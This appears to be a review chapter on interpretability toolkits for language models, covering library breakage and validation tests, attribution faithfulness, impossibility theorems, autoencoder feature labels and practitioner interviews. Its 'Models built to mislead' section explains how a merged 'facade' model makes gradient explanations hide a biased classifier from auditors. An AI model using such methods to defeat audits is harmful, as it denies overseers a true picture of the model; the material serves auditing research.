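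A quick test beforehand might not have caught the problem, because with only one prompt, the first text in the batch is the whole batch, and the edit works correctly under both versions. An older package page for nnsight includes two checks that would pass whether the layer returns a tuple or a tensor. One edits `output[0]` in GPT-2 on the prompt "Hello" and confirms that the activations are now zero. The other confirms that the last dimension of `output[0]` is 768. The current page drops the `[0]` for GPT-2's layers, which now return a tensor, but notes that attention blocks still return a tuple.

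Other changes are easier to notice. According to Transformers' *Release v5.6.0*, code that refers to a function called `rotary_fn` inside an attention block will break. Such code should stop with an error, which its owner can then fix. Both kinds of change may now arrive faster, because Transformers' developers announced with version 5 that they would publish minor releases weekly instead of every five weeks.

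### nnterp's names and tests

nnterp, which Clément Dumas presented in a paper in November 2025, adds uniform names to NNsight without rebuilding the model. It keeps a list of renaming rules for each architecture, such as `h` to `layers` and `attn` to `self_attn` for GPT-2. After loading, `model.layers_output[5]` refers to the output of the same layer in GPT-2, Llama or Gemma. It always returns a tensor, because nnterp checks what the layer returns and unpacks it if necessary. The original names also remain available. For an architecture that nnterp doesn't recognize, the user supplies a short list that states what the model calls its layers, attention blocks and other parts.

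nnterp runs four kinds of test whenever someone loads a model:

1. The outputs of the model's parts must have the expected shape. This test would notice if a layer's output had lost its batch dimension, as in the steering example.
2. The attention probabilities, also called attention weights, must add up to 1. They wouldn't if the software had picked up the raw scores from before the softmax.
3. Changing an internal value must change the model's output. An edit to a copy that the model never uses would fail.
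4. Skipping layers must "preserve causality", a condition that the paper doesn't define further.

According to Dumas, these tests caught the change in version 4.54 on the first day. They take little effort from the user, which is probably their main advantage, because users rarely check for faults they don't suspect.

nnterp's tests can't establish that a name points to the right place. If a renaming rule shifted every layer by one, the activations would still have the right shape and editing them would still change the output. Dumas describes the tests as sanity checks without a formal guarantee. Access to attention probabilities is the least reliable, because nnterp finds them by the name of a variable inside Hugging Face's code. nnterp's *Model Validation & Testing* warns that a model may also alter these probabilities after the point where nnterp reads them. Reading them also requires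 a slower version of the attention code. If the user has a version of Transformers or NNsight that the developers haven't tested, nnterp warns the user and recommends running the full tests by hand.

The number of supported architectures is unclear. Dumas's abstract gives 16 families with more than 50 model variants, while a later section gives 21 families. An appendix lists 26 model classes that passed testing, though four of them still lack access to attention probabilities. Classes aren't the same as families, since Gemma 3 alone accounts for two classes. The package page for version 1.3.0, by Dumas, gives no count. For a researcher who needs a particular model, the list of classes is more useful than the totals, but they can also load the model and see whether it passes.

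### Libraries for parts of the work

pyvene, from 2024, is another library for interventions. Instead of writing code that runs inside the model, the user describes which parts to change and how, and pyvene carries out the description. SAELens provides sparse autoencoders, including ready-made ones, so that a researcher doesn't have to train one before looking at a model's features. Neuronpedia is a website where people can browse features and steer models with them without installing anything.

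Researchers can't run large models on an ordinary computer, whichever toolkit they use, because the models need too much memory. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 80 billion parameters takes up 160 gigabytes before it processes any text. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) argue in *NNsight and NDIF* that hardware costs and the engineering involved prevent most researchers from experimenting on the largest models. They present the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared service that keeps large open models running. A researcher writes the same NNsight code as for a small model and adds `remote=True`, and NDIF runs the code next to the model and sends back the saved values. This works only for models that NDIF hosts, and the providers of closed models offer nothing comparable to the general public.

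nnterp now works with NDIF too, but with fewer safeguards. nnterp's *Documentation* explains that the remote option stops the software from loading the weights locally, and some of the tests can't run without them. The tests therefore offer less protection on the large models, where a failed experiment is most expensive to repeat.

### Chaining the libraries with Murano

A typical study needs several of these libraries. A researcher might record activations with NNsight, pick out features with SAELens and steer the model with custom code. They would then have to convert each tool's results and names for the next one. Murano, released in August 2026, connects these operations in a pipeline.

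In Murano, each operation is a step, such as "load prompts", "apply the logit lens" or "patch". A step declares which results it needs and which it produces, and all steps read from and write to one shared store. Before running a step, Murano checks that its inputs exist and have the declared type. A user can also check an entire pipeline in advance, to avoid running an hour-long first step only to find that the second is missing an input. Murano doesn't check that a step's output has the declared type, so a wrong type shows up only when another step tries to use the result.

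Steps use a shared address format to refer to parts of the model. For example, `L5.self_attn.h3.Q@p-1` refers to the query of attention head 3 in layer 5 at the last token. The query is the part of a head's computation that determines which positions the head attends to. Some operations accept only certain kinds of address, and only one operation accepts queries.

Bayat Makou and colleagues compared the libraries' documentation in August 2026. The table shows three of their seven categories. "Extra code" means users have to write code or install a companion library.

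| Library | Patching | Steering | Sparse autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | built in | extra code | extra code |
| NNsight | built in | extra code | extra code |
| nnterp | built in | built in | extra code |
| pyvene | built in | built in | built in |
| SAELens | extra code | extra code | built in |
| Neuronpedia | none found | built in | built in |
| Murano | built in | built in | built in |

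Murano is the only toolkit with all seven categories built in, but its developers made the comparison, and such comparisons usually favor the developers' own toolkit. "Extra code" can also mean very little code. In NNsight, for example, steering takes one line that adds a vector to a layer's output. Murano saves more code in longer studies. Its version of the patching experiment on attention heads takes 17 statements, compared with 35 in NNsight, although Bayat Makou and colleagues did not measure whether it saves users time.

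They tested Murano by repeating two published studies. In the first, Wang and colleagues (2023) worked out how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. They identified three "name mover" heads that copy the right name into the answer and two "negative" heads that work against it. When Murano's patching experiment ranked all 144 heads in the model, the same three were at one end and the same two at the other.

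Other results in that study were less clear. Wang and colleagues had also reported "S-inhibition" heads, which steer the name movers' attention away from the repeated name. Patching that influence through two of the three name movers weakened the preference for the right name by 28.9% and 22.8% of the gap between the original and changed texts, but patching it through the third strengthened the preference by 4.9%. When Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three name movers with their averages, the score rose from 3.484 to 3.520, so the model did no worse without them.

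The same heads had the largest effects when tested one at a time, but the two results may be compatible because the experiments treat the rest of the model differently. The head-by-head test holds all other attention heads at their original outputs, so none of them can compensate. Replacing the outputs with averages appears to leave later heads free to react, and some may compensate. If so, the name movers do copy the name in normal operation, but the model can do the task without them.

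The second study concerns the "truth direction" that Marks and Tegmark described in 2024. In Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, they subtracted the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. They then added this direction while the model read a false statement and measured how far the model moved towards calling the statement true. An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means the false statements score like true ones. For example, suppose the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE" averages 0.6 for true statements and −0.4 for false ones. If adding the direction raises the average for false statements to 0.48, it closes 0.88 of the gap, so the effect is 0.88.

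Murano's effect was 0.88 for adding the direction to false statements, compared with 0.85 in the original study, and 0.98 for subtracting it from true statements, compared with 0.97. The direction came from statements about cities and their negations but was tested on statements about translations from Spanish, so it evidently captures something broader than geography. The results agreed less closely when both studies used the activations to classify statements as true or false, with one of the 24 accuracy figures differing by 10.5 percentage points.

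In a third experiment, which had no original result to match, Bayat Makou and colleagues steered Gemma 2, a small Google model, with a sparse autoencoder feature for California. At a strength of 420, two of the four generated texts contained broken or repeated fragments of words, and at 2,000, all four became repetitions of "California" or "Sacramento". Turning up a feature strongly enough can make any model talk about the feature's topic, so such output is poor evidence that the model normally uses the feature in that way.

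Murano is built on nnterp, which is built on NNsight, which wraps Hugging Face's Transformers. Users of Murano therefore benefit from nnterp's tests when they load a model. They also depend on the maintainers of four projects to keep up with one another.

### A model that doesn't end in words

All of these toolkits have to make assumptions about the models they are used on. AllenNLP Interpret assumed that a model could return a loss. Much of the software for mechanistic interpretability assumes that a model outputs a score for every word in its vocabulary, which is true of language models but not of everything developers build from them.

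Reward models are an important exception. Developers train a reward model to rate answers by how much people would like them, then train a chatbot to produce answers with high ratings. A reward model is usually a language model whose final table $W_U$ has been replaced by a single list of weights, $w_r$. Its output is one number:

$$r = w_r \cdot h_{\text{final}} + b_r$$

Nadaf (2026) writes in *reward-lens* that this replacement "silently breaks each primitive", where primitives are basic operations such as the logit lens. The logit lens shows which words an activation favors, but a reward model outputs a rating instead of predicting words. If a library required a vocabulary table and used one from an ordinary language model, it would produce a neat list of words unrelated to the rating.

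reward-lens, from April 2026, replaces $W_U$ with $w_r$ throughout. Multiplying an intermediate activation by $w_r$ gives a provisional rating at that layer. Since every block adds its output to the residual stream, multiplying each block's output by $w_r$ also splits the final rating into one contribution per block. For a sparse autoencoder feature with direction $d_i$, the product $w_r \cdot d_i$ shows whether the feature raises or lowers the rating, without running the model at all. Patching becomes easier to set up, because reward models learn from pairs of better and worse answers, and each pair can supply the two texts.

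Nadaf built the library directly on Hugging Face's models because TransformerLens's higher-level functions required a vocabulary table. He had to write the hooks again and write adapters for each family of models, because the list of weights is called `score` in some families and `classifier` in others.

Some reward models don't fit the new assumption. ArmoRM, one of the two models in Nadaf's tests, rates answers on 19 objectives and weights them differently for each prompt, so it has no single $w_r$. By default, reward-lens uses the average of the 19 directions. A feature that raises one objective by 1 and lowers another by 1 would then appear to have no effect, although the model might give the first objective far more weight on a particular prompt. The library can also return all 19 directions separately.

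Nadaf ran both reward models on about 695 pairs of answers and compared each block's contribution to the rating with the effect of patching that block. The rank correlation between the two averaged −0.256 for one model and −0.027 for ArmoRM, on a scale from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). The contributions therefore did little to predict which blocks would change the rating when patched, even though they add up exactly to the final rating, as integrated gradients add up to the change in a score. Blocks that duplicate each other's work could cause this mismatch, because each contributes to the rating but patching only one has little effect.

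## How far can a toolkit's explanations be trusted?

A toolkit can carry out every step of a method correctly and still give its user a wrong idea of the model. For example, the contributions to a reward model's rating that Nadaf computed were exact but not predictive, so they could have misled a user in this way.

The best-known experiments on this problem date from 2018 to 2022. They used classifiers and question-answering models that are tiny by today's standards, so their numbers may not carry over to current models. Researchers who tested large language models in 2025 and 2026 have mostly found new versions of the same difficulties.

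### Inputs that make no sense to people

If a saliency method ranks words well, removing the lowest-ranked ones should leave the words that justify the prediction. Feng and colleagues tested this in 2018 by removing words in this way, a process called input reduction, and the words left were mostly nonsensical. A reading-comprehension model correctly answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with 78% confidence. Input reduction cut the question to the single word "did", and the model gave the same answer with 91% confidence.

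The procedure shortened questions to an average of 2.3 words, and the second sentence of an entailment pair to 1.5. Feng and colleagues gave crowd workers 200 examples from each task. On reading comprehension, the workers scored 81 with the full questions and 32 with the reduced ones. They had almost no preference between a reduced text and one cut to the same length by removing words at random.

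Another question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", about a passage that names the practice sites of two teams. The gradient ranked "Broncos" as the least important word, and removing it barely changed the model's confidence. A map that left "Broncos" unshaded would therefore be accurate, although a user might blame the toolkit. The model didn't need the team's name to give its answer, and Feng and colleagues count this as a failure of the model.

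They also found that a saliency map can change sharply when one supposedly unimportant word is removed. In "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?", removing such a word moved "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important. A saliency map gives each word its own score, as if the words contributed separately, but here a word's importance depended heavily on which other words were present.

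Feng and colleagues attribute the nonsense to overconfidence, because ordinary training never makes a model uncertain about fragments. They trained the models further to be as uncertain as possible on reduced inputs. Accuracy on normal examples changed by less than one percentage point, while the average reduced question grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) reports the same fault in image classifiers, some of which remained confident with 95% of a picture masked.

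### Models built to mislead

*Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (Wang, Tuyls and colleagues, 2020) showed that a developer can also deliberately make a model's explanations misleading. All four researchers had worked on the toolkit AllenNLP Interpret, and they attacked its methods.

Researchers trained a small "facade" model that favors no label but has very large gradients at chosen words, such as the first word of every text. They then merged it with a normal BERT classifier so that the merged model outputs the sum of the two. BERT determines nearly all of the merged model's predictions, while the facade dominates its gradients. The merged model made the same prediction as the original classifier on 99% of sentiment texts and 98% of entailment pairs.

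A small change to a model's score can greatly change its gradient, because a function can be steep without being large. The function 0.01 sin(1000*x*) never exceeds 0.01, but its slope reaches 10. If a developer adds it to a score that rises with a slope of 1, the score changes by at most 0.01, but the gradient can come almost entirely from the added function.

Integrated gradients is harder to manipulate. Along the path from the baseline to the input, the added function's rises and falls cancel, leaving only the small difference between its values at the two ends. But with many words, completeness limits only the sum of the scores, so individual words could still get large positive and negative scores that cancel out.

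The table shows how often the first word of a sentiment text got the highest attribution. For the last column, Wang and colleagues first trained the BERT classifier to have small gradients of its own.

| Method | Original model | Merged model | Merged model, BERT's gradients reduced first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 8.3% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 7.9% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| Integrated gradients | 2.2% | 2.8% | 47.8% |

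The toolkit's attacks also worked less well. With a facade that highlighted very common words such as "the", these words' share of the reduced sentiment texts rose from 22% to 62%. HotFlip wasted swaps on these common words before it reached the words that mattered.

The danger is greatest in an audit, where the developer may have something to hide. Wang and colleagues built a classifier that predicts from a biography whether someone is a surgeon or a physician, and biased it by removing most of the female surgeons and male physicians from its training data. In the original model, the plain gradient gave pronouns such as "he" and "her" 15% more attribution than the average token. In the merged model, it gave them 56% less than average, although the accuracy had hardly changed. An auditor who used integrated gradients would still have noticed the pronouns, which scored 54% above average.

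The attack requires control of the model's weights, so it poses little risk to developers who debug their own models. It doesn't work on LIME and SHAP because they don't use gradients, though other researchers have manipulated those methods' explanations in other ways. Wang and colleagues did not know whether one model could produce misleading explanations under every method at once. They recommend using several methods that are as different as possible.

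### When methods disagree

Following that advice often produces contradictory maps. In an example from Bastings and colleagues, a BERT model classified the sentiment of a film review containing the word "eastwood". The gradient's L2 norm gave "eastwood" the highest score of any token, gradient times input and LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients put it in the middle. A developer who suspects that the model associates certain names with a label can't tell from these maps whether it does.

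Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign, and mostly ignored the exact scores because different methods use different scales.

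Krishna and colleagues used these concerns to define measures of agreement between explanations. Feature agreement is the share of top features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement counts only those in the same position. If one method's top three words are "dull, plot, slow" and another's are "plot, slow, dull", feature agreement is 1 and rank agreement is 0.

One study applied six explanation methods to an LSTM that sorts news texts by topic and compared the 11 words each method ranked highest, a quarter of the average text. For most pairs of methods, rank agreement, the share of top words that both put in the same position, was below 0.1. Two random rankings of 44 words would average about 0.02 on rank agreement and 0.25 on feature agreement, which counts shared top words regardless of position, so the methods did agree somewhat, but not much. Even the plain gradient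 and gradient times input, which are closely related, shared only 61% of their top words.

Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because the methods answer different questions. The measures don't show how much is legitimate, or which explanation to believe when one is wrong.

In a separate study, 25 researchers and practitioners looked at conflicting explanations of a model that predicts defendants' risk scores. They favored Kernel SHAP in 67% of disagreements and gradient times input in 7%. A third of the time they cited a method's theory or publication date. Almost as often they chose the explanation that matched their intuition, meaning they chose the more plausible one.

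Krishna and colleagues also report that, of the 14 participants who had encountered disagreements in their own work, 86% either used arbitrary rules of thumb or didn't know how to resolve them. Seven had personal rules, five had no solution, and two proposed measuring faithfulness. "Arbitrary" is a little harsh for the personal rules, since their criteria included sound theory and good documentation.

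*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods a goal of the model's training. This may spare users some confusion, but agreement doesn't prove that the explanations are faithful. On Wang and colleagues' merged models, the gradient and SmoothGrad both misleadingly ranked the first word as most important.

### Models with a known answer

To find out which method is right, a researcher needs a model whose decision rule is already known. The planted-token tests by Bastings and colleagues provide one, because they chose the rule that the model learned. They used three kinds of rule. In the simplest, a single made-up token determines the label. In the second, that token determines the label only if another made-up token is also present. In the third, the order of two tokens determines the label.

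Learning these rules lowered the BERT models' average accuracy on ordinary texts by no more than 0.6 percentage points. For the rules that need two tokens, Bastings and colleagues also put a single planted token into some ordinary examples and left the labels unchanged. Without these examples, the model might have treated any text with a strange token as special.

These tests give the clearest evidence on whether a method can find a shortcut, but planted shortcuts are unusually simple. A made-up token that always determines the label is easier to detect than a real shortcut, such as relying on "3 out of 10" in a film review while also using the rest of the text. The tests also cover only rules that a user could recognize from highlighted words. The best method for BERT was not the best for an LSTM, so users can't assume that the best method for one model will do well on theirs.

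### Scoring explanations by deleting words

Most researchers test explanations on the unmodified model. In the deletion test, the software removes words one at a time, from highest attribution to lowest, and records the model's score after each removal until no words are left. The result is the area under the curve of these scores. An explanation with a smaller area counts as more faithful because the score fell earlier. The insertion test starts with an empty text and adds the words in the same order, so a larger area is better.

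For example, a model might score the review "an utterly gripping story" by starting at 0.1 and adding 0.5 for "gripping", 0.2 for "utterly", 0.1 for "story" and nothing for "an". Method A ranks the words in that order. Method B ranks "story" first, then "utterly", "gripping" and "an".

| Test | Start | After 1 word | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, method A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
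| Deletion, method B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Insertion, method A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| Insertion, method B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 |

Both tests correctly rank method A higher. Two related measures use a fixed selection of words instead of a whole curve. Comprehensiveness measures how the output changes when the selected words are removed, and sufficiency measures how well those words alone preserve it.

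The example works because its model handles missing words perfectly. Phrases like "an utterly story" are rare in a real model's training data, so its score may drop because the text is broken rather than because "gripping" mattered. A model's confidence can also stay high when the remaining fragment contains no evidence, as it did with the Tesla question.

One response is a procedure called ROAR (remove and retrain), in which researchers remove the features that an explanation ranks highest and train the model again, so that it becomes familiar with inputs that have gaps. But the retrained model may learn to use other words, and then the test no longer describes the original model. Krishna and colleagues point out that users often lack the access needed to retrain a model, and for a large language model the cost alone would usually rule it out.

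Another approach is to train the model with explanation in mind from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls attributions faithful if they predict, within a given tolerance for error, the effects of a stated set of changes, such as masking tokens. The changes must also be valid, which for masking means that the model saw masked contexts in training. Gradient methods don't meet this definition because the effect of a tiny change doesn't predict the effect of a large one, and perturbation methods don't meet it because they use inputs unlike the training data. Training on masked contexts would fix the second problem, but only for people who train their own models.

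### Tests on large language models

Researchers now run similar tests on generators, usually while presenting a new method. *Noiser* (2025) compares ten methods on six models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. On one dataset, SHAP was the best of the nine existing methods for Qwen2 with 1.5 billion parameters and the worst for Llama 3 with 8 billion. The tenth method, which the paper introduces, came first on all six models. These results call for some caution because eight of the ten methods have identical scores, to four decimal places, for two Gemma 2 models of different sizes, which looks like a copying error.

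*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) reports that its graph method improved five existing attribution methods in all 40 comparisons on two 8-billion-parameter models, by 11% on average. The comparisons used areas under perturbation curves, so they show that the method better predicts the effect of changing the input. The paper's conclusion that the method better captures the model's "causal reasoning" goes beyond this evidence.

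Some faithfulness scores depend on how much text the test leaves in place. Soft perturbation keeps each token with a probability set by its attribution. A method that gives ten tokens 0.9 each keeps nine of them on average, while one that gives a single token 0.9 and the other nine 0.1 keeps fewer than two. The output will change less under the first method, even if its attributions are uninformative. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects for this by making every method keep the same expected amount of text. Even with that correction, some methods pick out a small set of tokens that is enough to preserve the output, while others spread their attributions over nearly all the tokens.

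Deleting text may also have little effect on a model's output, because the model can draw on what it learned in training. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) describes tests that remove the sentences an explanation selected, generate a new text and check whether it still implies the original statement. On biographies, removal had a limited effect with every method, since a model can write plausible text about a person without those sentences. The model may still have used the sentences when they were present, even though it didn't need them. Simple methods that look for shared words scored better when the comparison measured similarity by word overlap.

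Much the same is true of methods that trace an output to training examples, such as the influence functions that AllenNLP Interpret added in 2021. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, 2025) reports that no method was best on all tasks, that simpler baselines were sometimes competitive, and that the results depended on each test's design.

### What the impossibility results prove

Better tests can't remove every obstacle, because some attributions don't contain the information users want. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) for methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's score minus its score (or average score) at the baseline. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's attribution depends only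 on that input's function.

For example, suppose two models each take one input, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. As the input goes from 0 to 1, model A's score rises steadily from 0 to 1. Model B's score rises from 0 to 2 at the halfway point, then falls back to 1. Under completeness, the input's attribution is 1 in both models. But if the input increases slightly from 1, model A's score goes up and model B's goes down. Someone who knows only the attribution can't tell which way the score will move.

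The theorem generalizes this under two assumptions. The baseline has to include values outside the neighborhood that the user is asking about, as 0 is far from 1 here. And the possible models have to be flexible enough to bend in between, which neural networks are and linear models are not. For any attribution and any behavior near the input, there is then a model that has both. Consequently, whatever rule a user applies to the attributions,

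$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the worst-case chance of detecting a behavior when it is present, and specificity is the worst-case chance of correctly ruling it out. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, and no rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

The guarantee has to hold for every model in a very large class, including contrived ones, so integrated gradients isn't necessarily wrong half the time on a particular model, and it might do better on trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested explanation methods on neural networks, using five tabular and three image datasets. In almost all of the experiments, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing, both at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output and at identifying features to which the output was sensitive. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes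 did much better on the tabular data, but not on images.

None of the datasets contained text. The theorem applies most directly to inputs that vary continuously, such as embeddings, but users usually want to know what would happen if a word were missing or different. They can find out by changing the word and running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues generally recommend this kind of direct test, though it can require many runs when there are many possibilities. In their example, reliably checking whether a model responds to small changes in ten pixels takes about 20,000 runs.

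*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features carry nearly the same information, no ranking of their importance can be faithful to each trained model, stable across models, and still put every pair of features in order. Suppose two words almost always occur together and a developer trains a model twice. One copy may rely mainly on the first word and the other on the second, with equal accuracy. A ranking that is faithful to each copy changes between them, and a ranking that stays the same is unfaithful to one. The paper proposes averaging attributions over many trained models and accepting ties between such features. That makes sense for learning about a dataset, but a developer who has deployed one of the copies needs to know what that copy does.

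### Labels that language models write

Toolkits that offer sparse autoencoders have a similar problem, though their explanations are written labels rather than scores. An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers usually have a language model read texts that activate a feature and write a label for it. A language model also tests the label, for instance by using it to guess which other texts activate the feature. No one knows the correct labels, so a mistake that both models make can go unnoticed.

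In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) present a visual tool that lets people check this process. They applied it to 16,384 features from one layer of Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Each feature came with 20 texts that activate it, labels from three language models and three automatic scores per label. Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours sorting features into five categories. They sorted a small number by hand, and a classifier trained on their choices sorted the rest.

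| Category | Features, by expert |
|---|---|
| Well explained | 7,319 to 8,403 |
| Noisy: the feature has no coherent pattern | 7,123 to 7,613 |
| Missed syntax: the labels omit a pattern in spelling or form | 70 to 1,187 |
| Missed context: the labels omit a topic or tone | 243 to 731 |
| Incoherent splitting: two features divide one idea arbitrarily | 18 to 57 |

If these counts are roughly right, most failures come from the autoencoder, and better prompts for the labeling models wouldn't fix them. Users also can't see some faults by looking at one feature at a time. One feature responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had its own feature. Each had a reasonable label, and an expert noticed the problem only by comparing the two.

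The counts are less reliable than the experts' agreement suggests. Kim and colleagues compared the results with a reference set of 233 features, using macro-F1, which weights the five categories equally and has a maximum of 1. The experts' hand-assigned labels scored 0.60 to 0.65, but the labels from their classifiers scored only 0.23 to 0.29, and classifiers assigned nearly all of the 16,384 labels. The reference set contains many difficult cases, so the classifiers may have done better elsewhere. One author decided the reference labels after reading a language model's suggestions, so they aren't independent ground truth.

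Automatic scores alone reached 0.36, just below the individual experts' overall results of 0.37 to 0.41, but the automatic method's mistakes were arguably worse for a user. It labeled 58% of the noisy features well explained and correctly identified only 10% of them as noisy, compared with 67% to 87% in the experts' results. Combining all three experts raised the score to 0.62. But every feature in the reference set had been labeled by hand by at least one of them, so that score doesn't show how well the combination would work on the other 16,151 features.

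Suggested labels can also mislead the people checking them. One expert read the labels before the texts and later reversed three decisions, while the two who read the texts first didn't have this problem. Kim and colleagues suggest that tools show the evidence first, which is easy to build into an interface.

### What a toolkit can and can't do about it

Toolkits can show users some of this uncertainty. Alongside a saliency map, the software could report how closely integrated gradients add up to the change in the model's score, how well LIME's linear model fits, and how the ranking compares with a random one in deletion and insertion tests. A ranking that does no better than chance is a clear warning. A good result is less informative because a different ranking might have scored best if the software had replaced the removed words in another way, so the report should state which replacement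 method it used.

Models with planted shortcuts are useful for testing the toolkit itself. When AllenNLP Interpret measured gradients at the top of a transformer instead of at the embeddings, it still produced normal-looking maps. A routine test with a planted token would probably have exposed the error. Bastings and colleagues have published modified datasets and models that developers can reuse, with a demonstration in the Language Interpretability Tool.

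A toolkit can also run several methods and mark the words on which they disagree. The methods should have different weaknesses, such as integrated gradients and a method that removes words. Adding SmoothGrad to the plain gradient would have falsely reassured an auditor about Wang and colleagues' models. A toolkit should also make it easy to edit the text and rerun the model, since that tests a specific suspicion directly.

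A toolkit can't supply a correct explanation to check its own explanations against when nobody knows what the user's model relies on. It also can't guarantee that a model's developer hasn't prepared the model for the methods an auditor is likely to use.

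## What do practitioners use, and what stops them from using more?

When Dhaini and colleagues asked fifteen people how they explain language models in their work, eight named SHAP, seven named LIME and six named gradient methods such as integrated gradients. Eleven of the fifteen said the methods they used were not sufficient for their goals.

Dhaini and colleagues contacted 94 people, 14 of whom agreed to an interview, and found one more interviewee through a referral. They held the interviews between December 2023 and September 2024. The interviewees came from nine countries and had two to ten years of experience in NLP. With only 15 interviewees, one person changes a percentage by almost seven points, and the researchers warn against generalizing from their figures.

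Some of the figures are also inconsistent. The paper counts ten interviewees from industry in one place and nine in another, perhaps because one of them works at a start-up's research lab. It reports that all fifteen interviewees used perturbation methods, but that total is the eight mentions of SHAP plus the seven of LIME, so it is right only if nobody used both.

### SHAP, LIME and little else

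Other studies also find that practitioners usually choose SHAP and LIME. *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022) draws on interviews with 26 practitioners in healthcare and policy. All had used methods such as LIME and SHAP, and 12 had also used gradient methods. The AllenNLP Interpret toolkit offered neither SHAP nor LIME.

SHAP and LIME suit classifiers, and most of the projects that Dhaini's interviewees described were classification tasks, such as detecting hate speech or matching résumés to jobs. We can therefore learn little from the interviews about how people explain chatbot output. Dhaini and colleagues expect practitioners to rely less on SHAP and LIME as they move to large language models, where these methods often take too much computation.

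In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 43 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Nine had used only models simple enough to read directly, so the main results cover the other 34. Of these, 24 had used feature attribution, which includes SHAP, LIME and the gradient methods, and only four had used mechanistic interpretability.

Much of the new research is about methods that few of the survey's respondents had tried. Moshkovitz and colleagues used the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer questions about papers from several conferences. Among 108 interpretability papers from the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading NLP conference, the model classed 27% as mainly about mechanistic interpretability and 9% as mainly about feature attribution.

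Most of these studies recruited people who already used explanation methods, so they can't show how many practitioners use any. *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023) offers a rare hint, because its 42 interviews were about the quality of machine-learning systems in general. Only one interviewee reported using explanation methods in production to make a system more trustworthy. Three others distrusted the tools because the explanations didn't always make sense. One of the three thought explanations got worse as a model used more features, and another thought they got worse as a model had more parameters.

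People who use the methods seem to find them helpful. In the 2026 survey, 26 of the 34 respondents said the methods had helped them significantly or moderately, and only one said they hadn't helped at all. This is consistent with the eleven interviewees' dissatisfaction, because a method can be helpful without being sufficient. An engineer might use LIME to find that a classifier relies on a suspicious word and still have nothing convincing to show a client.

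### Ten challenges and seven remedies

Dhaini and colleagues sorted the interviewees' difficulties into ten challenges in six categories. The last column of the table, which is not part of their analysis, marks the challenges that better software could solve.

| Category | Challenge | A matter of software? |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | No agreed definitions, standards or best practices | No |
| Concepts | Explanations that make sense to an engineer but not to a client or partner | No |
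| Concepts | Unclear legal requirements | No |
| Computation | High demands on computing power and memory | Partly |
| Computation | Explanations that arrive too late for real-time use | Partly |
| Computation | Usual methods that are infeasible for large language models | Partly |
| Performance | Models that are interpretable by design but less accurate | No |
| Evaluation | No agreed way to judge explanations or compare methods | Mostly not |
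| Tooling | Libraries that nobody maintains | Yes |
| Language and domain | Worse explanations outside English, and engineers who don't know the subject of the text | No |

The computational challenges are only partly about software because even efficient code has to run the model many times.

The complaint about tooling has changed since 2019, when Wallace and colleagues wrote that most code for explanation methods worked for only one model or task. The interviewees in 2024 had libraries to choose from, but some were no longer maintained, which made the methods harder to apply.

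Software can't fix some of the challenges, such as a lack of language or domain knowledge. In one case from the interviews, an NLP engineer has to interpret explanations of a model's decisions on medical texts. Even if a toolkit correctly highlighted the name of a drug, the engineer wouldn't know whether a doctor would consider it relevant.

The paper doesn't report how many people raised each challenge. It describes evaluation only as a common difficulty and attributes the complaint about libraries to "some experts".

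Industry interviewees also proposed seven remedies, two of which are software projects. One is to maintain the existing libraries and extend them from classification to tasks such as text generation. The other is an open platform for sharing explanation methods, metrics and datasets, as people share models on Hugging Face. A third remedy, methods that need less time and memory, is partly about software. The remaining four are benchmarks for explanations, datasets in which people have marked the reasons for each label, precise legal requirements, and explanations tailored to different users.

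Software therefore comes up more in the suggested remedies than in the challenges, perhaps because engineers tend to suggest things they can build. Some of the requested software already existed. Inseq had offered attributions for generated text since 2023, before the first interview, so part of the problem may be that practitioners don't know what is available.

Datasets with human-marked reasons would also help less than they seem to, because they measure whether an explanation is plausible to people, not whether it is faithful to the model. Suppose annotators mark "never arrived" as the reason a customer's message counts as a complaint, but the classifier actually relies on the exclamation marks. A faithful explanation would highlight the exclamation marks and score badly, while an unfaithful one could score perfectly by highlighting "never arrived".

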